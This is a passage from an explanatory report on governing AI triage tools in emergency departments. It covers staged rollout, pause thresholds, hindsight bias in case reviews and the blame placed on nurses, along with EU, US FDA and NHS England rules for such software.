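Introducing the tool in stages gives a fairer comparison than looking at one hospital before and after it adopts the tool. If six departments start using it in a random order, one each month, those still waiting show what would have happened without it. A bad flu season will affect both groups, so it is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the tool.

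Outcomes take weeks to arrive, so staff should also watch figures available the same day, such as the share of patients flagged and how often nurses disagree with the tool. A sudden change in either is a reason to check the tool, though it doesn't prove that the tool is wrong.

The hospital also has to decide before launch how many missed emergencies in a month would make it pause the tool. The choice is easier to make honestly then, before anyone's reputation depends on the tool. Suppose nurses alone miss four a month on average. Chance will produce eight or more in about one month in 20, so a hospital that pauses at eight has a 47% chance of pausing at least once in a year even if the tool has not increased misses. If the tool has doubled them, the hospital has only a 55% chance of noticing in the first month and a 79% chance within two. With a lower limit, the hospital would notice the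 problem sooner but pause needlessly more often.

### Reviewing a bad outcome

People who know that a decision ended badly judge it more harshly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases, each in two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate care" ratings by 31 percentage points.

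This bias can slowly undo a hospital's chosen threshold. Suppose the hospital counts a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at about 9%. Nurses send home 1,000 patients whose true risk of an emergency is 5%, and 50 of them have one. If a false alarm is one unit of harm, sending these patients home causes 500 units, while escalating all of them would have caused 950. But the hospital will review only the 50 emergencies, not the 950 patients who were fine. Because each reviewed patient plainly needed help, the reviewers will be tempted every time to recommend a lower threshold.

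Reviewers should first see the case as it looked when the nurse decided, without the outcome and mixed in with similar cases that ended well. They can then judge whether the estimate was reasonable and whether she followed the agreed threshold. Guarding against hindsight should not stop them from looking for patterns in outcomes across cases. If 90 of the 1,000 patients had emergencies when the tool predicted about 50, its risk estimates for them were almost certainly too low.

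### Who is responsible

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, this person absorbs the responsibility, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

When a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But federal investigators also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and failing to guard against inattention, which is predictable when someone has to watch a machine that rarely needs intervention.

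Triage nurses could easily end up in the same position. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes how nurses must interpret recommendations from complex models under pressure and remain accountable for the final decision. An assessor can check whether a nurse could realistically overrule the tool by looking at how many seconds she has, whether she can see the reasons for its advice, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with it. If she has 20 seconds and needs a manager's permission to overrule it, she cannot count as a safeguard in the safety case, and the hospital should not discipline her for following the advice.

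Whoever could have prevented the harm should be held responsible. The developer is responsible for defects and misleading claims, and the hospital for the threshold, staffing and monitoring. The contract should guarantee access to the logs, because without them nobody can tell a software fault from a staffing problem.

New European Union product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly treat software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A court may presume defectiveness or causation when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A tool that misses emergencies no more often than its stated error rate may not be defective, which would leave the patient with a claim against the hospital or no claim. In the United States, liability depends mostly on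 state law, and courts have decided few cases about medical AI.

People affected by a decision also need a way to challenge it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives them a right to a clear explanation of the part a listed high-risk system played in certain decisions that seriously affect them. An explanation that arrives by post comes too late for a patient in a waiting room. The 69-year-old woman needs to know that software helped set her place in the queue, that it gave weight to her normal pulse, and whom to ask for a second look. English hospitals have begun to offer something similar under Martha's Rule, which lets patients and families request an urgent review by a different team. A right to request a review would have helped the liver patients who could not appeal against their scores.

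### The European Union's AI Act

EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains that the Act lists as high-risk any AI that classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritises emergency services, or triages emergency patients. Developers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation dated 24 July postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The new date is 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emergency triage and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A triage tool may belong in either group. The European Commission considers some triage systems to be medical devices (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on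 classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*), which must already meet the separate law on devices.

Older systems may remain exempt for longer, because the Act generally covers systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

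The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Essential Services*, classify a chatbot that sorts people in a mental health crisis as high-risk, along with a wildfire system that recommends where to send crews. They exclude software that only transcribes emergency calls or forecasts how a fire will spread. Such software can still strongly influence a decision without making it. For example, a transcript that omits "can't breathe" may mislead everyone who reads it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines will not be binding even when final. The EU AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover advice in a crisis between states.

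### American guidance on urgent decisions

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, but Congress has exempted some software that advises health professionals. One condition of the exemption is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of mainly relying on it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time. It also says that urgency makes people more likely to rely too much on automated advice.

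Its examples show how much the time limit matters. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for the software in the second column.

| Regulated as a device | Not a focus of enforcement |
|---|---|
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Predicts the future risk of such events from weight, smoking and similar facts |
| Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury | Recommends care for chronic back pain |
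| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant |

Stroke-transfer algorithms, sepsis alarms and software that advises patients directly are also devices, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some of the patient software. The guidance is not binding. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't said when a decision becomes "time critical" and continues to focus on tools for professionals, which leaves developers of health chatbots with little new direction. The guidance also doesn't cover how a hospital should staff a triage desk or monitor a tool after buying it.

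### England's clinical safety standards

England comes closest to requiring a safety case for every clinical system. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. Manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. A hospital must assess the risks again for its own wards, which is sensible because a tool that is safe in one department can be dangerous in another.

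The current versions of the standards date from 2018. Patient Safety Learning's *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) argues that they were written for predictable software with fixed logic, whereas a language model may give different answers to the same question. NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards in 2025. Participants wanted to keep them compulsory but found gaps in how they covered AI and monitoring after launch, and said that checks on compliance were too weak.

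For now, health bodies need only "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has created that stronger duty and extended it to IT suppliers, and NHS England expects to use the new powers when it revises the standards. Its consultation closed on 11 September 2026.

A hospital can meet these requirements and still buy an ineffective tool. An expert panel cited in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* concluded that current standards mostly cover safety and process and "do not address effectiveness". *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* adds that emergency triage AI has no common evaluation standard, so it is hard to tell whether a new tool is better than an old one. Until there is a standard, a hospital could ask every supplier to run its tool on the same patients over the same months, without showing the output to staff.
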